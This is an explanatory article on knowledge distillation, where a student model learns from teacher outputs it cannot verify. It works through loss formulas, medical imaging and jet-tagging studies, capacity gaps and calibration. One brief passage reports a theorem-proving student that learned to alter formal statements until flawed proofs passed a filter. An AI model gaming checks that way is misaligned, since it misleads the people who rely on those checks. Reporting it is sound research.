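# What a weaker learner gains from a stronger teacher whose outputs it cannot fully verify

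## Teachers, learners and what a learner can check

Developers of machine-learning systems often train one model, the learner or student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger and more accurate, in which case the practice is called distillation. Training on a teacher's outputs saves developers the cost of collecting answers from people, but when nobody can check those outputs, the teacher's mistakes enter the training data along with its knowledge.

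Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*HuluOPD*, 2026) trained a single small model to read medical images as five specialist models would. There was one specialist each for ultrasound, pathology and dental imaging, and two for different kinds of eye imaging. Four of the specialists had eight or nine billion parameters (a network's adjustable numbers), and the smaller of the two students they tried had 0.8 billion. One test item shows a photograph of the back of an eye and offers six possible diagnoses. Before training, the small model chose dry macular degeneration and reported no haemorrhages. The specialist chose diabetic retinopathy and described small red lesions and yellowish deposits.

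The small model had only the specialist model's reading of each training photograph to learn from. Zhang and colleagues left reference answers out of the training because medical groups rarely release the labelled data behind their specialist models, and they wanted a method that needs only images and questions. They did use reference answers in the tests, where the student reached most of its teachers' performance but had also learned some of their errors.

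The ground truth is a reference answer that people accept as correct, independently of the teacher. It can be less certain than the name suggests. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cognitive diagnosis in which 298 of 635 cases needed a conference call to settle, and independent raters matched the final label only 78.3% of the time on average.

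The teacher can give the student its answer as a hard label or a soft label. A hard label names a single answer, such as "diabetic retinopathy". A soft label gives the teacher's probability for every option, including the unlikely ones.

### The distillation loss

The standard recipe comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to replace a group of networks, whose averaged predictions were good but took too much computation to provide to many users, with one small network. Rich Caruana and collaborators had already shown that such compression was possible. Hinton and colleagues added that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers describe how it generalises. For a picture of a BMW, a network gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one still many times larger than the probability it gives "carrot". A hard label names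 only one class, so it leaves out these ratios.

A network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit and written $z_i$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, so that very small probabilities become large enough to influence training. With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's and $y$ for the correct class, the loss is a weighted sum:

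$$L = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\Big[-\sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)}\Big] + \lambda\Big[-\log q_y^{(1)}\Big]$$

The first bracket is small when the student matches the soft label at temperature $T$, and the second is small when the student gives the correct answer a high probability at temperature 1. The gradients of the first bracket shrink roughly as $1/T^2$ as the temperature rises, and the factor $T^2$ compensates for this. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the correct answers than on the soft labels. Without ground truth, $\lambda$ is zero, so the second bracket drops out and the student is trained only to match the teacher.

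If we cut the eye photograph example to three options, the teacher's logits might be 4, 2 and 0, and the untrained student's might be 2, 0 and 1.

| | Diabetic retinopathy | Dry macular degeneration | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, T = 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Student, T = 1 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| Teacher, T = 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Student, T = 2 | 0.506 | 0.186 | 0.307 |

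At temperature 1, the first bracket is 0.867 × 0.408 + 0.117 × 2.408 + 0.016 × 1.408, or about 0.658 (with natural logarithms). At temperature 2 it is 0.970, and multiplying by $T^2 = 4$ gives 3.88. If a reference answer exists and it is diabetic retinopathy, the second bracket is 0.408 in both cases, because it always uses temperature 1.

Where the loss pushes the student matters more than how large the loss is. The gradient on each of the student's logits is $(q_i - p_i)/T$, so at both temperatures training raises the scores of the two diseases and lowers the score of "normal". The gradient for macular degeneration is 14% as strong as the gradient for retinopathy at temperature 1, and 37% as strong at temperature 2. A higher temperature therefore trains the student more on how the teacher ranks the answers it did not choose.

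Hinton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, and 74 when it also had to match the large one's soft labels at a temperature of 20. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after they raised a single number that had made it answer "3" too rarely. They tuned that number on the test set, so the figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. The student must have learned about 3s from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

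### Forward and reverse KL, off-policy and on-policy

A language model makes the same kind of choice for each token (a word or piece of a word), but from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 tokens instead of three diagnoses. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) write the soft-label loss for each token as the sum of the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which measures how spread out it is, and the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, or forward KL. Training the student doesn't change the entropy. In the example at temperature 2, the loss of 0.970 consists of 0.832 of entropy and 0.138 of forward KL, and training can reduce only the forward KL.

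$$\text{Forward KL} = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} \qquad\qquad \text{Reverse KL} = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Forward KL weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability, so it grows when the student gives too little probability to an answer that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL weights by the student's probability, so it grows when the student gives high probability to an answer that is unlikely under the teacher. At temperature 1, the forward KL in the example is 0.217 and the reverse KL is 0.470. The gap comes from "normal", to which the student gives 24.5% and the teacher 1.6%. This disagreement raises reverse KL substantially but has little effect on forward KL. The difference between the two measures matters once a student is too small to match its teacher everywhere.

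Distillation methods also differ in who wrote the text on which the two models' probabilities are compared. In off-policy distillation, the student trains on text the teacher wrote, usually a fixed collection prepared in advance. But when the student is used, it must continue its own text, including its mistakes, and the fixed collection may contain nothing similar.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from the teacher instead of a check on the final result.

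Developers can combine either divergence with either source of text. Zhang and colleagues first trained off-policy on 10,000 to 50,000 answers from each specialist, then switched to on-policy training with forward KL. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, describes using on-policy training with reverse KL to merge more than ten specialist teachers into one student.

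Distillation is now used for much more than compression, the problem Hinton and colleagues set out to solve. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) lists coding agents, safety models and domain assistants as current products of distillation, and observes that developers increasingly deploy students in place of the larger systems. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents and reported that the technique has moved from academic experiments into mainstream industry (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

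### How much of the teacher's work anyone can check

How many of the teacher's errors reach the student depends partly on which ones someone can catch first. At one extreme, a machine can check every output. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes training a model to write proofs in Lean, a proof assistant whose verifier returns 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else.

A proof can pass Lean's check and still prove the wrong theorem, if the formal statement differs from what the mathematician meant. The pipeline in *AIProver* (2026) therefore tests separately whether the output agrees with the intended statement. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that when a filter examines the proof but ignores the formal statement that goes with it, the student learns to alter the statement until a flawed proof fits.

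A check often covers only the final answer. Jiang and colleagues used questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, which come with an answer key. The key shows which option is right, but a written explanation also contains claims about symptoms, mechanisms and excluded diseases, and a correct final answer doesn't show that those claims are true. Jiang and colleagues add that experts who could check such explanations step by step are scarce.

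When checking every output is impractical, people check a sample. The *Pythagoras-Prover* team generated two million proofs for each model they trained, found it impractical to run them all through Lean, and audited 2,000 chosen at random. In *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models*, researchers used GPT-4o to turn radiology reports into disease labels and trained image classifiers on those labels. They had a radiologist annotate 210 of the reports to judge the labels' quality.

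Auditing a random sample gives an estimate of the error rate, with a margin of error. If an auditor found no faults in 2,000 randomly chosen proofs, up to about 0.15% of the whole collection could still be faulty, at the usual 95% confidence. In a collection of two million, that would be 3,000 proofs, and nobody would know which ones. For a clean audit of 210 reports, the limit is about 1.4%. That may be good enough to decide whether to use a teacher, but it doesn't remove the faulty items that the auditor never checked.

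At the other extreme, when Zhang and colleagues taught all five specialties at once, they used 344,000 image-and-question prompts and compared none of the specialists' outputs with a reference. The public datasets they drew on came with answers, but withholding them let the researchers imitate a hospital that has none and then measure the result.

### When checking is easier than producing

It takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 2,491, but only one multiplication to confirm that 47 × 53 works. Lean proofs are also harder to find than to check, because the writer must find useful steps among an enormous number of possible ones, while the verifier only has to confirm that each step follows the rules. In both cases the checker can skip the search because the output comes with the evidence that it is correct.

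Much of what a medical model writes comes with no such evidence. If the model reports a haemorrhage and gives its position, a doctor can look at that spot, but checking a report of no haemorrhages means going over the whole photograph, which is the work the model was supposed to save. A claim about how a disease causes a symptom is no easier to check, because judging it takes roughly as much knowledge as writing it. Even mechanical checks that each take little work add up, as the two million proofs show.

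### Strong to weak, and weak to strong

In ordinary distillation the ability runs from strong to weak. One experiment in *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) is typical, with a teacher of 30 billion parameters, students of 1.7 and 4 billion, and mathematics as the subject. The student is the party that cannot check. It may be unable to tell a sound solution from a plausible bad one, and the people running the training may be no better placed. (The student is "weak" only by comparison with its teacher, whereas in boosting, an older branch of learning theory, a "weak learner" is a rule that does slightly better than guessing.)

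Weak-to-strong training reverses the roles by having a weaker model label the data and a stronger model train on the labels. The developers hope that the student ends up better than the labels. When the student departs from a label on a hard question, the weak teacher cannot reliably tell an improvement from a new mistake. People who grade a model more capable than themselves are in the same position. The student may well know enough to recognise a bad label, but a loss that only measures agreement with the labels will push it to reproduce the bad ones too.

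Developers can use weak models without asking the student to copy their answers. The method in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) starts from two weak models, one better than the other, and builds an artificial teacher by adding the difference between their logits to those of the strong base model:

$$z_{\text{teacher}} = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

Here $z^{+}$ comes from the better weak model, $z^{-}$ from the worse one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Whatever the two weak models have in common, including shared limits, cancels out, leaving the direction in which one improved on the other. The method relies on that direction also improving the strong model, which the weak models cannot confirm. Weak-to-strong and strong-to-weak teaching also share techniques, and *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026)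 includes experiments on both.

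## Measuring what the learner gains and loses

A teacher changes a learner's accuracy mainly through the questions on which the two disagree. Before training, each test question falls into one of four groups: both teacher and learner are right (a share $a$ of the questions), only the teacher is right ($b$), only the learner is right ($c$), or neither is right ($d$). The teacher's accuracy is $a+b$ and the learner's is $a+c$, so the teacher's lead is $b-c$.

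Suppose that after training the learner gives the teacher's answer on a share $f$ of these disagreements, no matter who was right, and keeps its old answer everywhere else. Call $f$ the follow rate. The learner corrects $fb$ of its mistakes and gives up $fc$ of its right answers, so its accuracy changes by

$$f b - f c = f(b-c)$$

or the follow rate times the lead. A learner that follows this evenly can close the gap to a better teacher, but it can never get past.

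Learners need not follow evenly. A right answer may be easier to take up than a wrong one because it fits the other things the learner knows, and developers can widen the difference by filtering out some of the teacher's mistakes before training. With $f_R$ for the follow rate where the teacher is right and $f_W$ where it is wrong, the change in accuracy becomes $f_R\,b - f_W\,c$. The learner passes its teacher when this change is larger than the lead, which rearranges to

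$$(1-f_W)\,c > (1-f_R)\,b$$

The left side shows the correct answers that the learner kept even though its teacher got them wrong, and the right side shows the teacher's correct answers that the learner did not learn.

Take a learner with 60% accuracy and a teacher with 80%, where $b$ is 30% and $c$ is 10%.

| | Share of items | Right after training, f = 0.7 | Right after training, fR = 0.9, fW = 0.2 |
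|---|---|---|---|
| Both right before | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Only the teacher right | 30% | 21% | 27% |
| Only the learner right | 10% | 3% | 8% |
| Neither right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Learner's accuracy | | 74% | 85% |

In the last column, the learner keeps 8 points of its own knowledge and misses only 3 points of the teacher's, so it ends 5 points ahead of the teacher. The ceiling is 90%, because neither model can answer the remaining tenth. The outcome depends on more than the teacher's initial 20-point lead. With $b$ = 20% and $c$ = 0, the lead would be the same, but the same follow rates would give 78%, and no follow rates could take the learner past 80%.

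The formula leaves out several things that happen in real training. A student can forget something that both models knew, or replace its old answer with one that the teacher never gave. It can also learn enough from the teacher's right answers to solve a question that neither could solve before. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that a strong model trained on a weak model's labels was right on about 12% of the questions that both the weak model and a separately trained version of the strong one got wrong. Those questions had only two possible answers, so much of the 12% may be luck.

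When both models are wrong, the student may also replace its wrong answer with the teacher's. This leaves its accuracy unchanged but makes the two models' mistakes more alike.

### Five medical teachers and two small students

The medical experiment by Zhang and colleagues suits this kind of measurement because they used reference answers only to grade the results. Their students were HuluMed-4B, a general medical model with 4.4 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-0.8B, a general-purpose model about a fifth that size. Another language model judged whether each final answer matched the reference.

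| Average score on question answering | HuluMed-4B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.3 | 53.6 |
| One student taught by all five specialists | 72.9 | 68.9 |
| A separate student for each specialist | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| The specialists themselves | 77.7 | 77.7 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the second row as students reaching 94% and 89% of the teachers' performance with about 10% and 2% of their combined parameters. These percentages overstate the gain from training, since the untrained students already reached 75% and 69%. The share of the gap that training closed is a stricter measure. It was 75% for the larger student and 64% for the smaller.

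The results have other limits. Zhang and colleagues trained each model only once, so how much the scores would vary between runs is unknown. They also built four of the five teachers themselves, from public sources that overlap with the sources of the student's prompts. The fifth, a dental specialist, was an existing model that some of the same researchers had helped develop, and the students' gains with that teacher were among their largest.

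For each of the 87 source datasets with at least 100 test items, Zhang and colleagues compared the student's gain with the teacher's lead. HuluMed-4B gained about 0.7 points for every point of lead and Qwen3.5-0.8B about 0.6, and the gain disappeared where the teacher was not ahead. This fits $f(b-c)$, which gives a straight line through zero with the follow rate as its slope. The overall scores give similar ratios of 0.75 (14.6 points gained on a lead of 19.5) and 0.64 (15.4 points on a lead of 24.1).

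Results on individual benchmarks can fall far from this line. HuluMed-4B gained 18.4 of a possible 18.6 points on one set of questions about retinal scans, but only 1.9 of a possible 15.1 on PathMMU, a set of pathology questions. A shortage of prompts probably doesn't explain the small gain on PathMMU, because a student that learned from the pathology specialist alone, with almost four times as many pathology prompts, did no better on it.

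To separate $f_R$ from $f_W$, we need to split the items by whether the teachers were right. The specialist teachers were right on 97,001 items and wrong on 27,348. Both students' accuracy rose on the first group and fell about a third as much on the second. Since the first group has about 3.5 times as many items, the students corrected roughly 3 × 3.5, or ten to eleven, mistakes for every right answer they lost. Zhang and colleagues round this to ten.

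Another of their findings leads to the same ratio. The share of HuluMed-4B's errors that fell on items its teachers also got wrong rose from 38% before training to 64% after. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, it rose from 35% to 58%. Before training, HuluMed-4B was wrong on 41.7% of items, and 38% of that is 15.9% of all items. Its other errors, on 25.9% of all items, are ones a teacher could have corrected, and this share is $b$. The teachers were wrong on 22.3% of items, so HuluMed-4B must have been right where they were wrong on 6.4% of all items, which is $c$. The same calculation with the scores after training fills in the rest of the table.

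| Estimate | HuluMed-4B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the teacher right before training, b | 26% | 30% |
| Only the student right before training, c | 6% | 6% |
| Accuracy where the teacher is right | 67% → 87% | 61% → 83% |
| Accuracy where the teacher is wrong | 29% → 22% | 27% → 19% |
| Points gained and points lost | 16.1 and 1.5 | 17.1 and 1.8 |
| Net follow rates, fR and fW | 0.62 and 0.23 | 0.57 and 0.29 |

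These estimates are rough because they treat partial-credit questions as right or wrong and use published shares given in whole percentages. The ratio of gains to losses could therefore be anywhere from about 8 to 14. The follow rates are also net figures, because they include answers that changed for reasons other than the teacher.

Still, both students followed their teachers clearly more often when the teachers were right, even though nobody told them when that was. This selectivity wasn't enough to surpass the teachers. HuluMed-4B kept about 5 points of right answers that its teachers lacked but missed about 10 points that its teachers got right, so it finished about 5 points behind them.

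With unequal rates, the change in accuracy can also be written as $f_R(b-c) + (f_R-f_W)\,c$. The second term doesn't depend on the lead and is about 2.5 points for HuluMed-4B. So a small gain should remain even when the teacher has no lead, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues saw. But a gain that small is easy to miss in a dataset of a few hundred items, and they forced their fitted lines through zero.

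The students' remaining mistakes also became more like the teachers'. When teacher and student were both wrong, HuluMed-4B picked the teacher's wrong option in 72% of cases after training, up from 55% before. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, the figure rose from 44% to 65%. If these shares hold for all the questions, HuluMed-4B and its teachers now give the same wrong answer on about 12% of them, up from about 9%. A hospital that asks the student for a second opinion on a specialist model's answers could miss these shared errors.

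*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) describes the same pattern in small networks that classify jets (sprays of particles from a collider). These networks inherit their own teacher's mistakes, but distillation removes many more mistakes than it adds.

### Agreement with the teacher is not accuracy

The balance looks much worse when the teacher is no stronger than the student. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained more than 4,000 networks to find out how much of a student's resemblance to its teacher comes from distillation. They compared the students with networks that had never seen the teacher's outputs. In many of the experiments, the student had the same architecture and starting weights as its teacher, so it could in principle have become an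 exact copy. Unlike the medical students, these students also trained on the true labels.

One test used TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The teacher was right on 63.9% of the test images, and a network of the same design trained without the teacher was right on 64.0%. The two disagreed on 19.6% of images. A student whose loss gave the teacher's probabilities a weight of 90% disagreed with the teacher on 13.6% of images, and its accuracy was 64.2%. Distillation removed almost a third of the disagreements but barely changed accuracy, as $f(b-c)$ implies when $b$ and $c$ are nearly equal.

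The student's agreement with the teacher rose by about 12 points on images that the teacher got wrong, far more than on images that it got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues found this asymmetry wherever the teacher had a clear influence on the student, and they warn that distillation may amplify a teacher's errors.

Some of the asymmetry probably arises because agreement on right answers had less room to grow. A network trained on true labels already matches most of the teacher's right answers, but two networks are less likely to independently pick the same wrong class out of 200. So the result doesn't really contradict the medical one, where HuluMed-4B and Qwen3.5-0.8B had no labels and started about 20 points behind their teachers, which left them many right answers to learn.

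As a control, Mason-Williams and colleagues also replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class. On the same photographs, the best of these networks reached 65.7%, more than any distilled student. So when true labels are available, little of a student's improvement under distillation may come from the information in its teacher's outputs. Softer targets can help by themselves because they make a network less likely to become overconfident in its training labels.

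Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse a teacher that lacks part of the truth. They compare three functions: the truth $t_0$, the teacher $t$ and the student $s$. The imitation error is half the average squared difference between teacher and student, and the true error is the same quantity for truth and student:

$$E_{ts} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(t-s)^2\big] \qquad\qquad E_{t_0s} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(t_0-s)^2\big]$$

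Distillation reduces the imitation error, but users care about the true error. To relate the two, write $t_0-s$ as $(t_0-t)+(t-s)$, square it and take the average. The gap between them is then

$$E_{t_0s}-E_{ts} = E_{t_0t} + \mathbb{E}\big[(t_0-t)(t-s)\big]$$

where $E_{t_0t}$ is the teacher's own error. The second term depends on which side of the teacher the student misses.

For example, suppose the right value is 10 and the teacher gives 8. A student that gives 7 and a student that gives 9 have the same imitation error, 0.5, but their true errors are 4.5 and 0.5. A perfect imitator gives 8, so its imitation error is zero and its true error is 2, the same as the teacher's.

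Hara and Hino then build a model in which the truth, the teacher and the student are all small networks of the same type. The truth depends on a hidden factor that the teacher cannot represent, and a single number sets its strength. The student's updates use only the difference between teacher and student, so the missing factor never enters the training. Hara and Hino prove that strengthening this factor leaves the whole course of training and the imitation error unchanged, while the true error keeps rising. The true error rises faster when the truth is more complex. At the highest complexity and the strongest missing factor they tried, the gap between the true error and the imitation error reached about 0.27, while imitation errors in the experiments ranged from roughly 0.09 to 0.34.

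Comparing the imitation error with the gap separates two kinds of failure that developers would want to treat differently. If the imitation error stays high and the gap is small, the student is too small for the task. If the imitation error is low and the gap is large, the teacher is the problem, and a bigger student hardly helps. Measuring the gap requires ground truth. When that is unavailable during training, Hara and Hino recommend testing the teacher outside the distillation process.

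Hara and Hino's student is worse off than most real ones, because it starts with no knowledge and has no other way to learn about the missing factor. HuluMed-4B, by contrast, was right on about 6% of items that its teachers got wrong. The teacher's error in Hara and Hino's model is also systematic, because the same factor is missing from every example. They point to earlier work on linear models in which the teacher's errors were random. There, a student could end up closer to the truth than its teacher, because random errors partly cancel out over many examples.

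A teacher's probabilities can also be a misleading guide to the quality of its student's work. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared how closely small models' right and wrong solutions matched a larger teacher's probabilities, using 16 solutions per question. With a student of 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher of 32 billion, the wrong solution was the better match on about 35% to 38% of mathematics prompts. On SuperGPQA, a broad test of specialist knowledge, the figure was 65.6%, or 59.7% with a smaller teacher of 8 billion parameters. A student trained to match its teacher more closely would often move towards a wrong answer.

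### What a headline score hides

The discussion so far has been about which answers are right. In Wang's view, most distillation research stops there and implicitly assumes that a student with its teacher's score has its teacher's abilities. A score reflects only what the test measures, so two models can have the same score and still differ in how they handle unusual inputs, whether they cite evidence that supports their answers, or when they decline to answer. A student can even pick up traits unrelated to the task.

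Wang cites work on models that process computer code. Researchers rewrote programs without changing what they did, then checked whether student and teacher still responded alike. The method revealed discrepancies in up to 62% of behaviour that ordinary accuracy tests had missed, and under deliberate attack the students' performance fell by up to 285% more than their teachers'. Both numbers are worst cases from one field. Wang asks developers only to state which abilities matter for the intended use, which ones the student lost, and why the loss is acceptable.

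Distillation can change how a student expresses uncertainty without affecting its score. A teacher that writes text could answer most questions in several ways, but the usual training set contains only one answer to each. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained ten copies of DistilGPT2, a small language model, on single answers from the older and larger GPT-2 to biomedical questions. The students' answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's. A single answer doesn't show whether the teacher would give it nearly always or only occasionally.

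When Cui and Pei gave the students five answers to each question instead of one, the similarity between the students' answers and the reference answers rose from 0.319 to 0.353 (1 would mean an identical meaning by this measure). It reached 0.365 when they also averaged the five answers or weighted them by how much they varied. The students' variability also matched the teacher's more closely, although the match remained weak.

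The narrowing does not always occur. In another experiment, Cui and Pei gave 20 students the same starting weights and teacher answers, and these students varied very slightly more than the teacher. Simple classifiers trained on the teacher's hard labels were also about as uncertain as the teacher. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so it is hard to say how large the effect would be in current models.

A model can also state its confidence in words, for example by ending an answer with "Confidence: 0.85". It is well calibrated if answers with a stated confidence of 85% are right about 85% of the time. A learner that copies a well-calibrated teacher's confidence will generally not be well calibrated itself. In the worked example at the start of this section, the teacher is right on 80% of items and might state 80% confidence on average. If the learner is right on 74% and copies the teacher's confidence,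 it is overconfident by 6 points on average.

The problem is larger when the teacher can see something that the student cannot. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the medical one, studied self-distillation in *The Illusion of Certainty*. In self-distillation, teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher also sees a worked solution or feedback on the answer. The teacher is right to be nearly certain when it can see the solution, but the student learns to sound equally certain and has no solution to look at when people use it.

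The team tested this on Qwen3-8B. On science questions, distillation raised the model's accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1% and its average stated confidence from 89.7% to 97.2%. The team describes this as worsening overconfidence, but accuracy rose more than confidence, so the gap between them shrank from 58.7 to 48.1 points, which still left the model badly overconfident.

The results on tool use, where the model has to call outside software correctly, are more worrying. Accuracy rose only from 64.7% to 67.6%, while average confidence reached 99.6%. Before training, the model stated higher confidence in the correct response than in the incorrect one in 39.6% of pairs, counting ties as failures. After training, this fell to 8.5% because the model stated near-total confidence in almost every answer, so a user could no longer use its confidence to decide which answers to check. But on the science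 questions, the same measure improved from 30.7% to 38.7%.

As a remedy, Zhang, Peng and colleagues propose taking the answer from the teacher but basing the confidence on how often the student is right. They sample several answers from the student for each question, check them, and write the share that are correct into the training text in place of the confidence the teacher would have stated. On tool use, average confidence fell to 69.9%, close to the accuracy of 70.6%. On the science questions, the correction went too far, leaving confidence at 38.2% when accuracy was 50.0%.

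This method needs a way to check the student's answers. Where none exists, the team suggests estimating the share from how consistent the answers are with one another and with the teacher's. But a mistake that student and teacher share could then be taken for a certainty, and such mistakes became more common with training in the medical experiment.

Less is known about agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains why their confidence might be even less reliable after distillation. Small departures from the teacher add up over a long task, until the student faces situations that the teacher would have handled but the student cannot. A confidence estimate fitted to the teacher is then too high for the student. The survey found no study that measured whether a student agent's confidence matches how often it completes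 whole tasks.

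## Choosing a teacher the learner can follow

A stronger teacher has more right answers to pass on, but the student may reproduce a smaller share of them. The gain is roughly the lead times the follow rate, which can fall as the lead grows. In the earlier worked example, a lead of 20 points and a follow rate of 70% gave a gain of 14 points. A teacher with a lead of 30 points but a follow rate of only 40% would give a gain of 12 points. Researchers call it a capacity gap when a better teacher produces a worse student.

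### Students that cannot keep up

In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) showed the effect in image classifiers. They used teachers of increasing size to train ResNet18, a fairly small network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| | No teacher | ResNet18 as teacher | ResNet34 as teacher | ResNet50 as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's error | 30.24% | 30.57% | 30.79% | 30.95% |
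| Teacher's own error | | 30.24% | 26.70% | 23.85% |

The largest teacher's error was more than 6 points lower than the smallest teacher's, but its student did 0.4 points worse than the smallest teacher's student. All three students did slightly worse than a network trained without a teacher.

Cho and Hariharan tested whether the students matched their teachers without benefiting or failed to match them. Using a set of smaller images, they counted how often student and teacher gave different answers. One student disagreed with its smallest teacher on 4.05% of test images and with its largest on 4.81%. A weaker student disagreed with them on 6.32% and 7.01%. The students were therefore failing to match their teachers. Distilling in two steps, through a medium-sized network, worked no better than distilling directly from the large one.

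Dropping the teacher partway through training and finishing on the true labels alone reduced the ImageNet students' errors to between 29.0% and 29.4%, lower than without a teacher. Students also learned better from teachers whose own training had been stopped early. The first method requires true labels, so a learner without them can use only the second.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch*, partly attribute capacity mismatch to the soft labels. They found that larger teachers give more similar probabilities to the various wrong classes, so the student learns less about which wrong answers are nearly right. Exaggerating the differences between those probabilities made large teachers more useful. Cho and Hariharan had tried something similar by raising the temperature, without success, so the two accounts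 are not entirely consistent.

### A scaling law for distillation

If the best teacher depends on the student, it would be useful to predict which teacher is best for a given student. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that a student's size alone determines the best size for its teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested a more general relation on language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The student models learned to predict web text using only the teacher's probabilities as training targets. The researchers measured success by the students' loss on real text, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability.

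They write the student's loss $L_S$ as the teacher's loss $L_T$ plus a shortfall $G$:

$$L_S = L_T + G, \qquad G = \frac{1}{L_T^{\,c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$N_S$ is the number of parameters in the student and $D_S$ the number of tokens it trains on. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on that many tokens. The other symbols are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, so a student with unlimited size and training text would match its teacher exactly. The middle bracket compares the teacher with what the student could achieve alone, and the law's behaviour changes around $L_T = d_1\tilde L_S$.

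The capacity gap follows from how $G$ depends on $L_T$. If the teacher's loss falls by 1%, the first term falls by 1% of $L_T$, but $G$ rises by about $s$%, where $s$ lies between $c_0$ for a very strong teacher and $c_0+c_1$ for a very weak one. The student therefore benefits only while $sG$ is smaller than $L_T$.

In an example with $L_T = 2.50$ and $s = 4$, the better teacher takes 0.025 off the loss of a student whose shortfall is 0.30 but adds 0.012, so the student improves. For a smaller student whose shortfall is 0.80, the same change takes off 0.025 but adds 0.032, so the student gets worse.

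The fitted law predicted losses to within about 1%. A teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so two teachers with equal losses were interchangeable. The capacity gap is therefore a gap in the ability to learn, which depends only partly on size. The loss of the best teacher for a given student falls as a power law as the student grows. The linear relation between teacher size and student size that earlier work reported is a special case that holds when every teacher has had the compute-optimal amount of training for its size.

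Busbridge and colleagues also worked out when distillation beats ordinary training on the text itself. There are two conditions:

- The student's budget of tokens or computation must stay below a threshold, which is higher for larger students. Given enough data, ordinary training always catches up.
- The teacher must already exist, or have other uses. If a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, spending the whole budget on the student gives a better model.

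When a large budget has to cover both training the teacher and running it, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student. The teacher has to process every token the student trains on, and a larger teacher costs more to run.

The comparison assumes that ordinary training is possible. Web text allows it because the next word serves as the reference answer. A hospital with unlabelled images doesn't have that option, so the first part of the law, on how strong the teacher should be, is more relevant to such users.

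### Six teachers and five jet taggers

A teacher can be too strong in image classification and language modelling, but in one particle physics study, stronger teachers were nearly always better. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar distilled each of six teachers into each of five students. The networks had to distinguish jets produced by top quarks from those produced by lighter quarks or gluons. The students had about 200,000 parameters, roughly a tenth as many as a typical teacher, and trained on 1.2 million simulated jets. The loss gave the true labels a weight of 0.3 and the teacher's soft labels 0.7.

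The main measure was background rejection. The researchers set each network's threshold to accept half of the top-quark jets, then counted how many other jets it wrongly accepted. A rejection of 500 means that the network accepted one in 500 of those other jets. The student figures below are averages over the five designs, each trained three times.

| Teacher | Teacher's rejection | Students' average | Lowest and highest student |
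|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 405 | 384 and 425 |
| ParT | 394 | 442 | 423 and 458 |
| MIParT | 467 | 476 | 448 and 488 |
| L-GATr | 528 | 526 | 512 and 537 |
| L-GATr-slim | 541 | 535 | 513 and 546 |
| OmniLearned-S | 546 | 544 | 501 and 565 |
| ParT, pretrained | 644 | 568 | 525 and 604 |

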